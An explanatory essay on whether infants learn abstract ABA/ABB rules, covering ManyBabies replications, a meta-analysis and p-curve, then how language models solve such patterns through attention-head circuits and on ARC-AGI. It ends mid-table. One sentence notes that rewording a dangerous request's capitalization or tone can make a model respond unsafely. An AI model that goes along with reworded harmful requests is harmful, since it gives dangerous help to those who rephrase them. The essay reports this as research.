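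Researchers are now using brain imaging to study the ManyBabies question. *Shedding light on functional near-infrared spectroscopy and open science practices* describes a collaborative project, led by Gervain, that examines how infants learn and apply rules with fNIRS. McMillan and colleagues report that a parallel project is measuring infants' pupils, which respond without the infant deciding where to look. If infants' brains or pupils react to sequences that break the pattern they have just heard, the infants learned something that looking times did not show. The researchers would still need to show that the reaction depends on the familiarization, because newborns respond to repetition even without it.

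## Why did the meta-analysis find an effect that the large replications did not?

The replications conflict with a meta-analysis as well as with one small study from 1999. In *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams pooled nearly two decades of experiments and found an average effect of 0.25, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.40. If looking times vary as much as they did in the Dutch replication, an effect of 0.25 means that looking times differ by about 9% between the two kinds of sequence. Visser and colleagues ruled out an average difference of more than about 3%.

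The pooled average probably mixes real effects, found under some conditions, with estimates inflated by small samples and selective reporting. Nobody knows the proportions.

### What the meta-analysis pooled

Rabagliati and his co-authors searched Google Scholar, asked other researchers for data and posted calls on two mailing lists. They kept studies in which infants under 24 months heard or saw three-item sequences that followed one repetition pattern, and were then tested on new sequences that followed either the same pattern or a different one. They excluded brain-imaging studies, such as Gervain's work with newborns. This left 20 reports from 11 laboratories, covering 1,318 infants in 63 experiments. Seventeen of the reports were journal articles, one was a conference paper and two were unpublished master's theses.

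They divided the experiments into 95 records, one for each combination of stimulus, age group and training pattern, and calculated Hedges' g for each. A positive g means a novelty preference and a negative g a familiarity preference. The precision of a record depends on its standard error:

standard error = √(2(1 − r)/n + g²/2n)

Here n is the number of infants and r is the correlation between an infant's looking times for the two kinds of sequence. If infants who look long at one kind also look long at the other, r is high, and comparing each infant with itself removes much of the noise. With 16 infants, r = 0.5 and g = 0.25, the standard error is about 0.25, so the confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.75. One such study provides almost no evidence about whether infants learn the pattern, which is why researchers pool studies.

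The records are not fully independent. Marcus co-authored five of the 20 reports, which supplied more than a third of the records, and the pool also includes the three 1999 experiments. Rabagliati and colleagues used a model that allows results from the same paper or laboratory to resemble each other. This gives a more realistic interval, but it can't remove a bias that the studies share.

The studies' results also varied far more than chance would explain. Q, the usual statistic for testing such variation, was 302, but it would be about 94 if every record measured the same effect. Assuming about 14 infants per record, the average here, and a correlation of 0.5, this implies that true effects vary between records with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. If they follow a bell curve around 0.25, about a quarter of them are zero or negative. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular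 experiment should find.

Rabagliati and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement among the studies. Effects were 0.20 larger for spoken syllables than for other stimuli, and 0.22 larger for stimuli that the researchers classed as meaningful to infants, which included syllables, faces, pictures of dogs, and tones that infants had first heard in a conversation. Once the analysis accounted for meaningfulness, speech made no significant further difference. But adding meaningfulness, speech and age to the model only reduced Q, a measure of variation among study results, from 302 to 290, so nearly all of the disagreement remained unexplained.

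The meta-analysis found no reliable change with age, and no significant difference between ABA and the patterns with an immediate repetition (ABB and AAB). It interpreted the second result as support for Marcus's view that infants learn rules over variables, because a simple repetition detector should find ABA harder. The support is weak because infants who have heard ABA can still notice the repetition when ABB appears in the test, as Gervain and Werker had pointed out.

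### How p-curve works

Rabagliati and colleagues used p-curve to check whether publication bias could explain the pooled average. This method, which the psychologists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons introduced in 2014, uses only the significant results and examines how their p-values are distributed between 0 and 0.05.

If there is no effect, every p-value is equally likely, so of 20 significant results, about four should fall below 0.01 and about four between 0.04 and 0.05. If the effect is real and each study has 50% power, about 11 of the 20 should fall below 0.01 and only one or two between 0.04 and 0.05. Statisticians call this second distribution right-skewed. If researchers keep adjusting their analysis until p drops below 0.05 (p-hacking), the results tend to pile up just under 0.05.

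The test first divides each significant p-value by 0.05. Suppose three studies report p-values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.03. If there were no effect, 2% of significant results would be at least as strong as the first, 20% at least as strong as the second and 60% at least as strong as the third. Combining these probabilities gives about 0.06, which is not quite low enough to reject the idea that all three were lucky. A fourth study with p = 0.002 would lower it to about 0.01.

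Because determined p-hackers can push results well below 0.05, the method's developers also recommend running the test on the half of the curve below 0.025. A set of studies passes if the half curve gives a probability below 0.05, or if both curves give one below 0.1. These are the results for rule learning:

| Experiments | Significant results | Full curve | Half curve | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
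| All | 36 | <0.001 | <0.001 | Yes |
| Speech | 18 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | Yes |
| Other stimuli | 18 | <0.0001 | 0.0035 | Yes |
| Meaningful stimuli | 26 | <0.001 | <0.001 | Yes |
| Meaningless stimuli | 10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | No |
| Novelty preference | 28 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | Yes |
| Familiarity preference | 8 | 0.60 | 0.53 | No |

The experiments with meaningless stimuli, such as geometric shapes and plain tones, narrowly missed significance on the first test. They were also not significant on a second test, which checks whether a set of studies contains less evidence than studies with 33% power would produce. These ten results are too few to show whether infants can learn from such stimuli.

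The familiarity preferences clearly failed, containing less evidence than studies with 33% power would. Rabagliati and colleagues argue that they are probably false positives. Studies of infants who have learned a rule and prefer novelty will very rarely find a significant familiarity preference, whereas studies of infants who have learned nothing will find significant preferences for familiarity and novelty equally often.

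Opposite preferences could have cancelled out in ManyBabies 3 only if some familiarity preferences were real, and the eight significant ones in the literature look like noise. But eight results are few for a p-curve, and chance alone doesn't explain them well. If there were no effect, each study would have a 2.5% probability of finding a significant familiarity preference, so it would take about 320 experiments to produce eight, and the p-curve data set had 64 records.

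### A new experiment with hand gestures

The same paper reports a new experiment meant to confirm that infants learn better from meaningful stimuli. The researchers tested 63 seven-month-olds, about half in North America and half in Europe. The infants watched silent videos of a woman making three hand shapes in ABB or ABA order. When their attention had dropped by half, they saw new hand shapes in both orders.

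Before this, one group had watched two women use other gestures in what looked like a conversation. A second had watched the women make the same gestures facing away from each other, and a third had watched nothing. The researchers predicted that only the first group would learn the pattern.

Across all 63 infants, looking times for the new and the familiar pattern differed by about 2% (p = 0.70). The conversation group looked longer at the new pattern (p = 0.037, effect size 0.49), and the other two groups looked slightly longer at the familiar one. But the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.23). They differed only in a follow-up analysis of how looking changed over the test trials.

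Rabagliati and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that readers can still be reasonably confident because the result fits the meta-analysis. That argument works only if the meta-analysis is sound, and a p-value of 0.037 in one group of 21 is also the kind of result a biased literature would contain. The group that had watched nothing did not reproduce the result of a 2012 study, by Rabagliati, Marcus and others, in which infants had learned ABB from similar gestures. The researchers accept that the 2012 study, which is one of the 20 reports in the meta-analysis, may have overestimated what infants can do.

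### Did the meta-analysis find publication bias?

Geambașu and colleagues write that the meta-analysis "found indications of publication bias" in this literature, and call this worrying. But the meta-analysis concluded that the evidence for rule learning was statistically robust and that publication bias could not explain the most important results. Someone who knows the meta-analysis only through the replication might wrongly conclude that it had discredited the effect.

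They did think bias, along with low power, was probably part of the reason the studies with meaningless stimuli failed the p-curve test, and that bias could also explain the occasional familiarity preferences.

Geambașu and colleagues also say that most of the pooled studies had sufficient power, but the meta-analysis reports high power for its own pooled regressions and describes infant studies as usually underpowered. They list age among the factors that the meta-analysis showed to matter, although none of its tests of age was significant.

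The literature may still be biased. A p-curve test can show that selective reporting does not fully explain a set of results, but it does not show how much selective reporting has inflated them.

### How surprising are the 1999 results if the true effect is 0.25?

A calculation shows that the meta-analysis doesn't vindicate the 1999 study, even if the effect is real but smaller than Marcus and colleagues found. The calculation assumes that the true effect is 0.25 for every infant population and procedure, that an infant's two looking times correlate at 0.5, and that the differences between them follow a bell curve.

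The spread of the difference scores is √(2(1 − r)) times the spread of looking times. With r = 0.5 this factor is 1, so the average difference is also 0.25 standard deviations of the difference scores. As in the earlier calculations, a study of 16 infants then has about 16% power, and about 60% of infants should look longer at the inconsistent sequences. That is about 29 infants out of 48, and in 1999 it was 46. The chance of 46 or more is

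48 × 0.6⁴⁷ × 0.4 + 1,128 × 0.6⁴⁶ × 0.4² + 0.6⁴⁸

where 1,128 is the number of ways to choose the two exceptions. This comes to about one in a hundred million.

The figure depends heavily on the correlation. At r = 0.8, each infant would have a 65% chance of looking longer at the inconsistent sequences, and the probability of 46 or more doing so would be about one in two million, which is still far too small for luck to be a reasonable explanation.

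The average difference would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations of the difference scores to give an even chance of 46 or more. The pooled studies vary a lot, but an effect this large would still be about three standard deviations or more above their average. The 1999 results are therefore nearly as puzzling if the effect is of ordinary size as they are if there is no effect. This calculation isn't evidence of misconduct, and it doesn't count against an average effect of 0.25 in the other studies.

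Follow-up studies planned around the 1999 effects could have produced many unpublished null results. A laboratory that used the smallest of those effects, 0.76, would have thought that 16 infants gave it about 80% power. If the true effect was 0.25, five out of six such studies would have failed to find a significant effect. Bergmann, Piccinini and colleagues (2018), who analysed 12 meta-analyses of early language development, warn against planning studies around famous early results for this reason. The typical study in their collection had 18 participants, and the median power was 44%.

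### How a pooled average can survive a null result

**Unpublished failures** can inflate a real effect, but they could not have produced the published results by themselves. If infants never learn these rules, the 28 significant novelty preferences are all false positives. At a false-positive rate of 2.5%, it would take about 1,120 experiments to produce them, with more than 23,000 infants at the average sample size, and eleven laboratories could not have run that many.

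The 64 records still include more significant results than a constant effect of 0.25 would produce. With 21 infants per experiment and a correlation of 0.5, power is about 19%, so about 12 records should be significant, but 36 were. Real differences between studies could explain much of this excess. If true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, about 25 records should be significant, about 21 of them novelty preferences and 4 familiarity preferences. Selective reporting may account for the rest, but the estimate is too rough to establish that anything is left to explain.

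*Addressing Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* examined a collection of infant meta-analyses in the MetaLab database, including this one. About 11% of the data points came from unpublished work, and leaving them out did not change the estimates. This is mildly reassuring, but the unpublished results that meta-analysts find may differ from the ones they never hear about.

Infant researchers lose many participants to crying and inattention, and have to judge which infants were too fussy to include. In the gesture experiment, the researchers tested 101 infants and excluded 38, using criteria from earlier studies. When samples are small, a few exclusions can change the result. Suppose 20 infants have no preference on average, and a researcher drops the two who looked longest at the consistent sequences relative to the inconsistent ones. The remaining 18 will show an apparent effect of about 0.2,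 nearly as large as the pooled average.

Flexible choices would greatly reduce the number of hidden failures needed. If they raised the rate of false novelty preferences from 2.5% to 20%, 140 experiments would be enough to produce 28 of them. Nobody has shown that this happened in the rule-learning studies, and researchers could make such choices without meaning to bias their results.

**The limits of p-curve.** Flexible choices often produce p-values that cluster just under 0.05, and the p-curve for rule learning had the opposite shape. However, *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) concludes that selective reporting can leave no visible trace, and that tests for it lose power when true effects differ enough between studies. The rule-learning studies differ a great deal, so their p-curve could miss selective reporting.

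A set of mostly false results can also pass a p-curve test if it includes a few strong ones. For example, suppose 15 of 20 significant findings are false positives with p-values spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, and the other five come from large real effects with p = 0.0005. The test gives a combined probability of about 0.005, and the half curve passes as well. It would be correct to conclude that selective reporting does not explain all the findings, even though three-quarters of them are false. In the rule-learning data, some of the strong results come from the 1999 study itself.

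Statisticians disagree about how serious such problems are. *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values* showed that p-curve gives unreliable effect sizes when studies differ substantially. The method's developers disputed this in *P-curve Handles Heterogeneity Just Fine* (2018). Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, went further and advised against using the tests at all. One of their objections is that the tests are not monotonic, so stronger evidence in one study can weaken the combined result. Simonsohn (2025), in *P-curve works in practice*, broadly agreed that the method can have the undesirable properties they listed, but denied that this matters in practice.

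The rule-learning analysis relies on the disputed part of p-curve in one place, where Rabagliati and colleagues estimate that the studies reporting novelty preferences had 82% power on average. That would be unusually high for infant research, and it implies that about four in five exact repetitions should succeed. Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026), a blog post that favours a rival method, notes that p-curve predicted a 91% success rate for a large replication project in psychology in which 36% of the replications succeeded. The power estimate therefore deserves little weight. The finding that some of the novelty preferences are not due to selective reporting is much safer.

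The effect may be real but depend on the materials, so that infants learn these patterns from some and not from others. If true effects vary as widely as the disagreement between studies suggests, a null result in one procedure is compatible with a positive average. But both replications used spoken syllables, which the meta-analysis had found to be among the most favourable stimuli. If the meta-analysis is right, they should have found an effect larger than 0.25.

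Geambașu and colleagues suggest that the English-like syllables may not have been meaningful to Dutch infants. The meta-analysis classed all spoken syllables as meaningful, though it acknowledges that meaningfulness is "in the eye of the beholder". Researchers could make the explanation testable by rating how meaningful the stimuli are before running the study.

Experienced researchers may also find conditions that work by piloting several versions of an experiment. Gerken, for example, reported evidence of learning only after changing a design that had failed in her pilot. Revising a design this way can uncover a real effect, but repeated attempts can also produce a positive result by chance. The published paper would look much the same either way, and only testing a new sample under the final conditions would distinguish the two.

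### Meta-analyses and multi-lab replications elsewhere

Other topics in psychology show the same gap as rule learning. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, found 15 topics that had both a meta-analysis and a multi-lab replication with a plan fixed in advance. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the topics, and the meta-analytic effects were on average about three times as large as the replication effects. The researchers suspected publication bias and selective reporting.

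Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the same 15 topics and found that the meta-analyses were still informative. Topics with larger pooled effects also had larger effects in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72. The line that best fits their data is

replication effect = −0.18 + 0.80 × meta-analytic effect

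For a pooled effect of 0.25, this predicts a replication effect of 0.02. The prediction is rough because it rests on only 15 data points, mostly on topics from social psychology with adults. Still, a multi-lab result close to zero is about what one should expect after a meta-analysis like this one.

Lewis and colleagues then asked whether publication bias could explain the whole gap. They assumed the worst case, in which journals publish significant results in the expected direction and almost nothing else. Under that assumption, those significant results provide no evidence of an effect, so they averaged only the remaining studies. Among the 13 topics where they could do this, the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17. For 8 of the 13, the adjusted effect was still larger than the one found in the replication.

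This worst case accounts for selection by significance, but not for every way an analysis can be biased. Lewis and colleagues also proposed explanations that involve no bias. One is that original researchers tailor their materials to the people they test, while a multi-lab project usually gives every laboratory the same ones. In one of the 15 topics, for example, people imagine meeting a member of another social group. Nearly all the replication sites used Muslims as that group, in nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differ. The studies in the meta-analysis had chosen groups to suit the local setting.

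Lewis and Frank repeated a category-learning study that had originally found an effect of 1.49. Their first attempt found 0.17, and their fifth, after they had removed small differences in method, found 0.71. Such cases are a reason not to treat one null result as final. This applies less to rule learning, because the Dutch laboratories had already used the original sound files and a procedure very close to the original.

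The same worst-case analysis would be easy to run for rule learning because the meta-analytic records are public in Rabagliati's data set *Abstract Rule Learning* (2021). If the average effect in the non-significant studies were still well above zero, a real effect under some conditions would be much more plausible.

Meta-analyses and replications sometimes agree, including in infant research. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication* (Zettersten, Cox and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of infants' preference for the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults often use with babies. Its pooled effect was 0.35, the same as in the first ManyBabies project, which tested more than 2,700 infants. An earlier meta-analysis had estimated the effect at 0.67, but it contained incorrect effect sizes and covered about half as many studies.

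That preference is easier to measure than rule learning, since infants don't have to learn anything during the experiment. The meta-analysis and the multi-lab data also agreed only on the average. In the multi-lab data, the preference depended on infants' age and the testing method, but in the meta-analysis it depended on neither. A meta-analysis that gets the average right can therefore still be wrong about when an effect appears. This is a reason to be cautious about the idea that meaningful stimuli are the key to infant rule learning, since most of the evidence for it comes from comparing studies that also differed in many other ways.

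## Can today's language models learn and apply abstract rules?

Today's language models can apply abstract rules. Given two examples of ABA or ABB and the start of a third, a language model from 2024 completes the pattern correctly about 95% of the time, even when the items are arbitrary pieces of text. As of late 2026, the best models also solve most puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule. It is less clear how much of this they learn on the spot and what it means for Marcus's argument.

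### Small networks that learn sameness

Marcus's derivation relied on the one-hot code, which leaves the weights for a new item untrained. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) agreed with him about that code and showed that any code with a separate unit for each yes-or-no property has a similar problem. When they instead represented each item as a list of random numbers, every input unit was active for every item, so training adjusted all the weights that a new item would use.

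With such a code, a network can judge sameness by simple arithmetic. Suppose each item is a pair of numbers, and four hidden units compute a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂, b₁ − a₁ and b₂ − a₂, with negative results replaced by zero. Their sum is

|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|

The absolute differences between (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.1) sum to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. For two identical items, the sum is always 0. To prove that a solution exists, Geiger and colleagues hand-picked weights that compute this kind of sum, then checked whether training would find a solution. A network with 100 hidden units reached nearly perfect accuracy on new items after training on a little over 1,000 labelled pairs.

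Geiger and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on all 380 ABA sequences that can be made from 20 items, with no labels and no sequences that broke the rule. An ordinary language model would have the same trouble predicting unseen items as Marcus's network, so they had theirs output a list of numbers and took the item whose numbers were closest as its answer. Given a new item, the best version learned to continue with a different item and then return to the first.

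This took tens of thousands of training examples, counting repeats, and the network had mastered the training sequences long before it could generalize. Geiger and colleagues note that people in such experiments usually hear dozens to hundreds of examples.

Marcus could reply, as he did to Negishi, that units that can hold the numbers for any item already work as variables. Geiger and colleagues thought this kind of argument "increasingly seems terminological". Marcus's other standard objection, that the teacher applies the rule, fits their labelled pairs but not their ABA network, which learned only by predicting the next item.

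### From the failures of 2018 to the success of 2023

Identity rules are only one kind of abstract generalization, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued more broadly that networks cannot recombine familiar parts. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this by training recurrent networks to translate simple commands into sequences of actions. The networks did well on commands similar to those in training, but a network that had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and the single word "jump" could not carry out "jump twice". This failure resembled the one in Marcus's simulation with "a blicket is a", except that Lake and Baroni's network had already learned to produce the action for "jump".

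Griffiths and colleagues report that later architectures had the same trouble even when researchers trained them on perfectly systematic data, so a better design was not enough by itself.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on a stream of small tasks, each with its own rules. For example, one task might show that "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" three red circles and "lug" a blue circle, then ask for "lug fep". Memorizing what "dax" means would not help, because the next task might use the word differently. The network could reduce its error only by inferring the meanings from the examples and combining them. They concluded that networks can be as systematic as people if they practise this skill.

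People are not perfectly systematic on such tasks, and Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks trained this way match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a metalearning network that handled combinations of colours and animals it had not studied and, like people, did better when related examples came in blocks.

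Lake and Baroni had to design the stream of training tasks, and no child gets such a curriculum. Language models get something similar without anyone designing it, because predicting the next word of a document often means picking up a pattern from earlier in the same document. Griffiths and colleagues treat in-context learning as a form of this training.

### How a language model completes "ks ixe"

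Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on Marcus's two patterns and examined its internal workings. One prompt consisted of the lines "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and the unfinished "ks ixe", which should be completed with "ks". The tokens are random, so associations between them don't help. Guessing between the first two tokens of the unfinished line would be right half the time, while Llama was right 95% of the time.

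Llama is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It processes text in 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head at one position compares a "query" with a "key" at each earlier position, then copies the "values" from the positions that match best. The head can match on one kind of information and copy another.

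Yang and colleagues propose that the model completes the pattern in three steps:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads** in the early layers compare each token with the others on its line. At the end of the first line, they register that "iac" matches the first token, and pass on the position of the match with little about "iac" itself. At the end of the second line, they do the same for "ptest". Both tokens now carry the same label, which we can call A.
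2. **Symbolic induction heads** in the middle layers work at the end of the prompt, after "ks ixe". They attend to the ends of the two finished lines, where the label was A both times, and predict that A comes next.
3. **Retrieval heads** in the late layers find the token that plays the part of A on the current line, and copy it. The model outputs "ks".

If the finished lines had been "iac ilege ilege" and "ptest yi yi", the label in the first two steps would have been B, and the retrieval heads would have copied "ixe".

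### The causal tests

Attention patterns matched this account, but a head can attend to the right place without affecting the answer. Yang and colleagues therefore interfered with the heads. They built pairs of prompts that follow different rules but have the same answer:

| Prompt | Finished lines | Unfinished line | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | iac ilege iac; ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ABA | ks |
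| 2 | ilege iac iac; yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ABB | ks |

They ran the model on prompt 2, saved the output of one head and inserted it while the model processed prompt 1. If the head carries the token "ks", the swap should change nothing. If it carries the rule "repeat the second item", the swap should push the model towards "ixe", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. The score for each head is

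score = (preference for "ixe" over "ks" after the swap) − (the same preference before it)

If the model favours "ks" by 5 points before the swap and by 2 after it, the score is (−2) − (−5) = 3. Heads in the early and middle layers had positive scores at the positions where the three-step account predicts them. Yang and colleagues used a second kind of pair to find the retrieval heads, keeping the rule the same but exchanging the two tokens on the unfinished line.

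They also switched heads off, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring or random heads instead, the model kept working until nearly all of its roughly 5,000 heads were off.

The labels are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads, and it was more than 98% accurate on entirely different tokens. But those outputs also contained some information about the particular tokens in the prompt. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model probably implements only an approximation of the three steps, and compared this to the way people's logical reasoning depends on what they are reasoning about. That version based its causal scores on 20 prompts, all of which the model had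 answered correctly, so it gives little information about what goes wrong in the other 5%.

The layout of the prompt may matter too. The middle heads are largely the same ones that produce function vectors, which are compact summaries of a task that researchers can insert into another prompt to make the model perform it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that function vectors for the same concept are almost unrelated when they come from prompts in different formats. Models did contain representations that were more stable across formats, but these did not drive performance. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) concludes more generally that an intervention can work even when the representation is not invariant. The label A may therefore be abstract with respect to tokens but still depend on how the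 prompt presents them. The circuit could still satisfy Marcus's definition, which requires only that a rule hold for every item.

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models from four families. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had the three kinds of head and solved the task almost perfectly with ten examples. The GPT-2 models, which date from 2019, did poorly and had no robust abstraction heads. The researchers also found the three stages when models solved analogies between letter strings and between words, though for word analogies the heads involved varied more from one relation to another.

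### Two readings of the circuit

Yang and colleagues point out that both sides of the old dispute can cite this result in their favor. On one reading, it supports Marcus, because the models that solve the task appear to have developed variables and operations over them. The 2026 survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* likewise describes the circuit as a learned form of variable binding.

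On the other reading, the result counts against Marcus, because nobody programmed the variables and the model developed them while learning to predict text. In his 2022 essay, Marcus had classed the deep learning systems of the day among those that cannot acquire symbol manipulation even with suitable training, but ordinary training was enough, at least for identity rules.

The evidence that training can produce this machinery is stronger than the evidence that the machinery is necessary. Yang and colleagues found one way of solving the task, but they looked for heads that behaved like steps in a symbolic procedure, so they could easily have missed contributions of another kind. GPT-2's failure suggests that the circuit is needed, but GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways. Whether the subtraction in Geiger and colleagues' network involves variables depends on how "variable"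 is defined.

A defender of Marcus can answer that a transformer has built-in structure, because its designers gave it a general way to compare any two items and copy information from one position to another. Yang and colleagues mention both features as possible reasons the circuit emerged. Dominey and Ramus's network also needed a built-in memory and a check for matches before it could reproduce the infant results. On this view, the transformer is a successful example of the implementational connectionism that Marcus hoped to revive.

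This is partly right, but GPT-2 is also a transformer, and it failed. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights and the smallest Gemma-2 model has between 2 and 3 billion, so size alone probably does not explain the difference. Training data may matter more. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a model with only two layers can learn abstract templates if its training data consists of sequences that follow them. Geiger and colleagues' recurrent network learned ABA without any attention heads, which is evidence that attention is not necessary. Attention probably makes identity rules much easier to learn, but a model also needs suitable training to learn them.

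### Are the tokens really new?

Yang and colleagues made sure that the examples in a prompt shared no tokens, but they drew all the tokens from the model's vocabulary. Llama's training had included "iac" and "ks" and had adjusted the numbers that represent them. In Marcus's terms, the test items lie inside the training space. His derivation concerns items that never appeared in training, so Llama's success does not contradict it.

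A stricter test would use symbols that never appeared in training. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) does this by training networks on one alphabet and testing them on another. The evidence on unseen symbols is mixed. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) found that a model's flexible use of context breaks down on tokens it has never seen. Some models could handle unseen tokens for a time but lost the ability as training went on. Repeatedly resetting weights during an early part of training preserved the ability by keeping the model from relying on what it had memorized about each token.

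Language models almost never encounter an unseen token, because their tokenizers break new words into familiar pieces. A tokenizer would split "blicket" into two or three fragments that the model has seen many times. The objection therefore has little bearing on what deployed systems can do. It matters more for theories of learning, where Geiger and colleagues' networks are better evidence because they were tested on items they had never seen. Infants are an imperfect comparison too, since "wo" resembles sounds they already know.

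### Learning a rule or selecting one

Ordinary text is full of repetition. Names recur in stories, programs reuse variable names, and tables repeat entries across columns. A model trained on trillions of words has had ample practice at detecting repeated items, so two examples in a prompt might only indicate which familiar pattern to use.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found direct evidence for this. She found the same three-stage circuit in all three models she tested, Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In Gemma, the smallest, accuracy on the ABA rule was 17% after one example, and accuracy across both rules was 93% after four examples and 99% after ten. As examples were added, the most important attention heads stayed nearly the same, but their effect grew by a factor of up to eight.

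Wessel then gave Gemma two tokens with no examples of the rule. It completed the pattern as ABA 1% of the time. When she inserted the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 attention heads, saved from a prompt with ten ABA examples, the rate rose to 56%. Outputs saved from ABB examples made the model complete the same two tokens as ABB 73% of the time. Outputs from other heads had almost no effect. Wessel concluded that the mechanism for following the rule is in the weights before the model sees any examples.

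The prompt therefore acts more like a signal that strengthens a pattern Llama and Gemma already have than a lesson in what sameness is. The same may be true of adults who pick up ABA after a few examples, since they have encountered repetition all their lives. Wessel also cautions that the task has a very simple structure, like a table of three columns in which the last copies one of the others. She saw the same strengthening in letter-string analogies, which involve no copying, but left open whether richer kinds of reasoning work this way.

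### Unfamiliar variants, and where the best models stand

A learner that has only practised common patterns should struggle when a task changes but its rule stays the same. Letter-string analogies can test this. For example, if "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "i j k" should become "i j l". In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and models this kind of problem with a shuffled alphabet, so solvers had to find the next letter in an unfamiliar order. According to *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy fell sharply for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while people did about as well as before. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reports that the 136 human participants outperformed every model. One kind of error was to replace the last letter with a fixed character.

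Taylor Webb, a co-author of the circuit study, and his colleagues Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that models do better on shuffled alphabets when they can run code for operations such as counting. This suggests that some of the failures came from losing track of positions in the alphabet rather than from missing the analogy. In making this argument, they also concede that the models were unreliable without help.

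Those models are now several generations old. A more current measure is ARC-AGI, a series of tests devised by the researcher François Chollet. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles, each with a rule that the solver has to infer. The third, from March 2026, puts the solver into small games without instructions or a stated goal. People can solve all of its games. The table combines results from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, with scores for the standard setup given by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

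| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, model keeps its reasoning between moves | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The gap between the last two columns is a reason to be careful with claims that a model cannot generalize. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored very low on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the shortfall to the test software. With two settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first.

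The best models now also play efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. These rules and shorthand are more literally symbols than the labels inside Llama, since the model writes them out and reads them back.

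Developers can practise on the public ARC puzzles, so their models may know the format even when the rules are new. Models behind the frontier also still have uneven abilities. Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, though the setup may account for part of that gap. Griffiths and colleagues describe a different kind of unevenness, in which changing the capitalization, spelling or tone of a dangerous request leads a model to respond unsafely. Capitalization should not affect the response of a system that has learned a general rule about such requests.

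### Two examples, after trillions of words

Language models learn identity rules from fewer examples in a prompt than the infants in the 1999 study heard. Llama needed two examples and Gemma about four, while the infants heard 48 sequences in two minutes of speech. But before that, in training, language models need at least ten thousand times as many words as a human learner gets. When researchers train them on a human-sized amount of text, their command of language is much less impressive.

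Part of this gap comes from the training method rather than from neural networks as such. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the previous year's contest had scored 24.03% on the private leaderboard. Specialized training can evidently replace much general training on text, as it did for Lake and Baroni's network.

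Still, no model in this section learned an identity rule from scratch in two minutes. The large replications suggest that infants may not either, so it is no longer clear how fast a network should have to learn one. Griffiths and colleagues recommend training networks on input closer to what children receive. A network trained on seven months of speech, and then on 48 ABA sequences, would be a much fairer comparison with an infant than Llama is.

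## How much weight do infant findings deserve in an argument about AI?

Comparing a network with infants is useful only if psychologists know what infants can do. Rule learning is one of four well-known findings that the ManyBabies consortium has tested in many laboratories at once. One replicated, one gave a confusing result and two did not replicate. How much weight an infant experiment deserves in an argument about AI therefore depends on the kind of experiment and on what the argument uses it for.

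### Four large tests

| Project | Question | Infants analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
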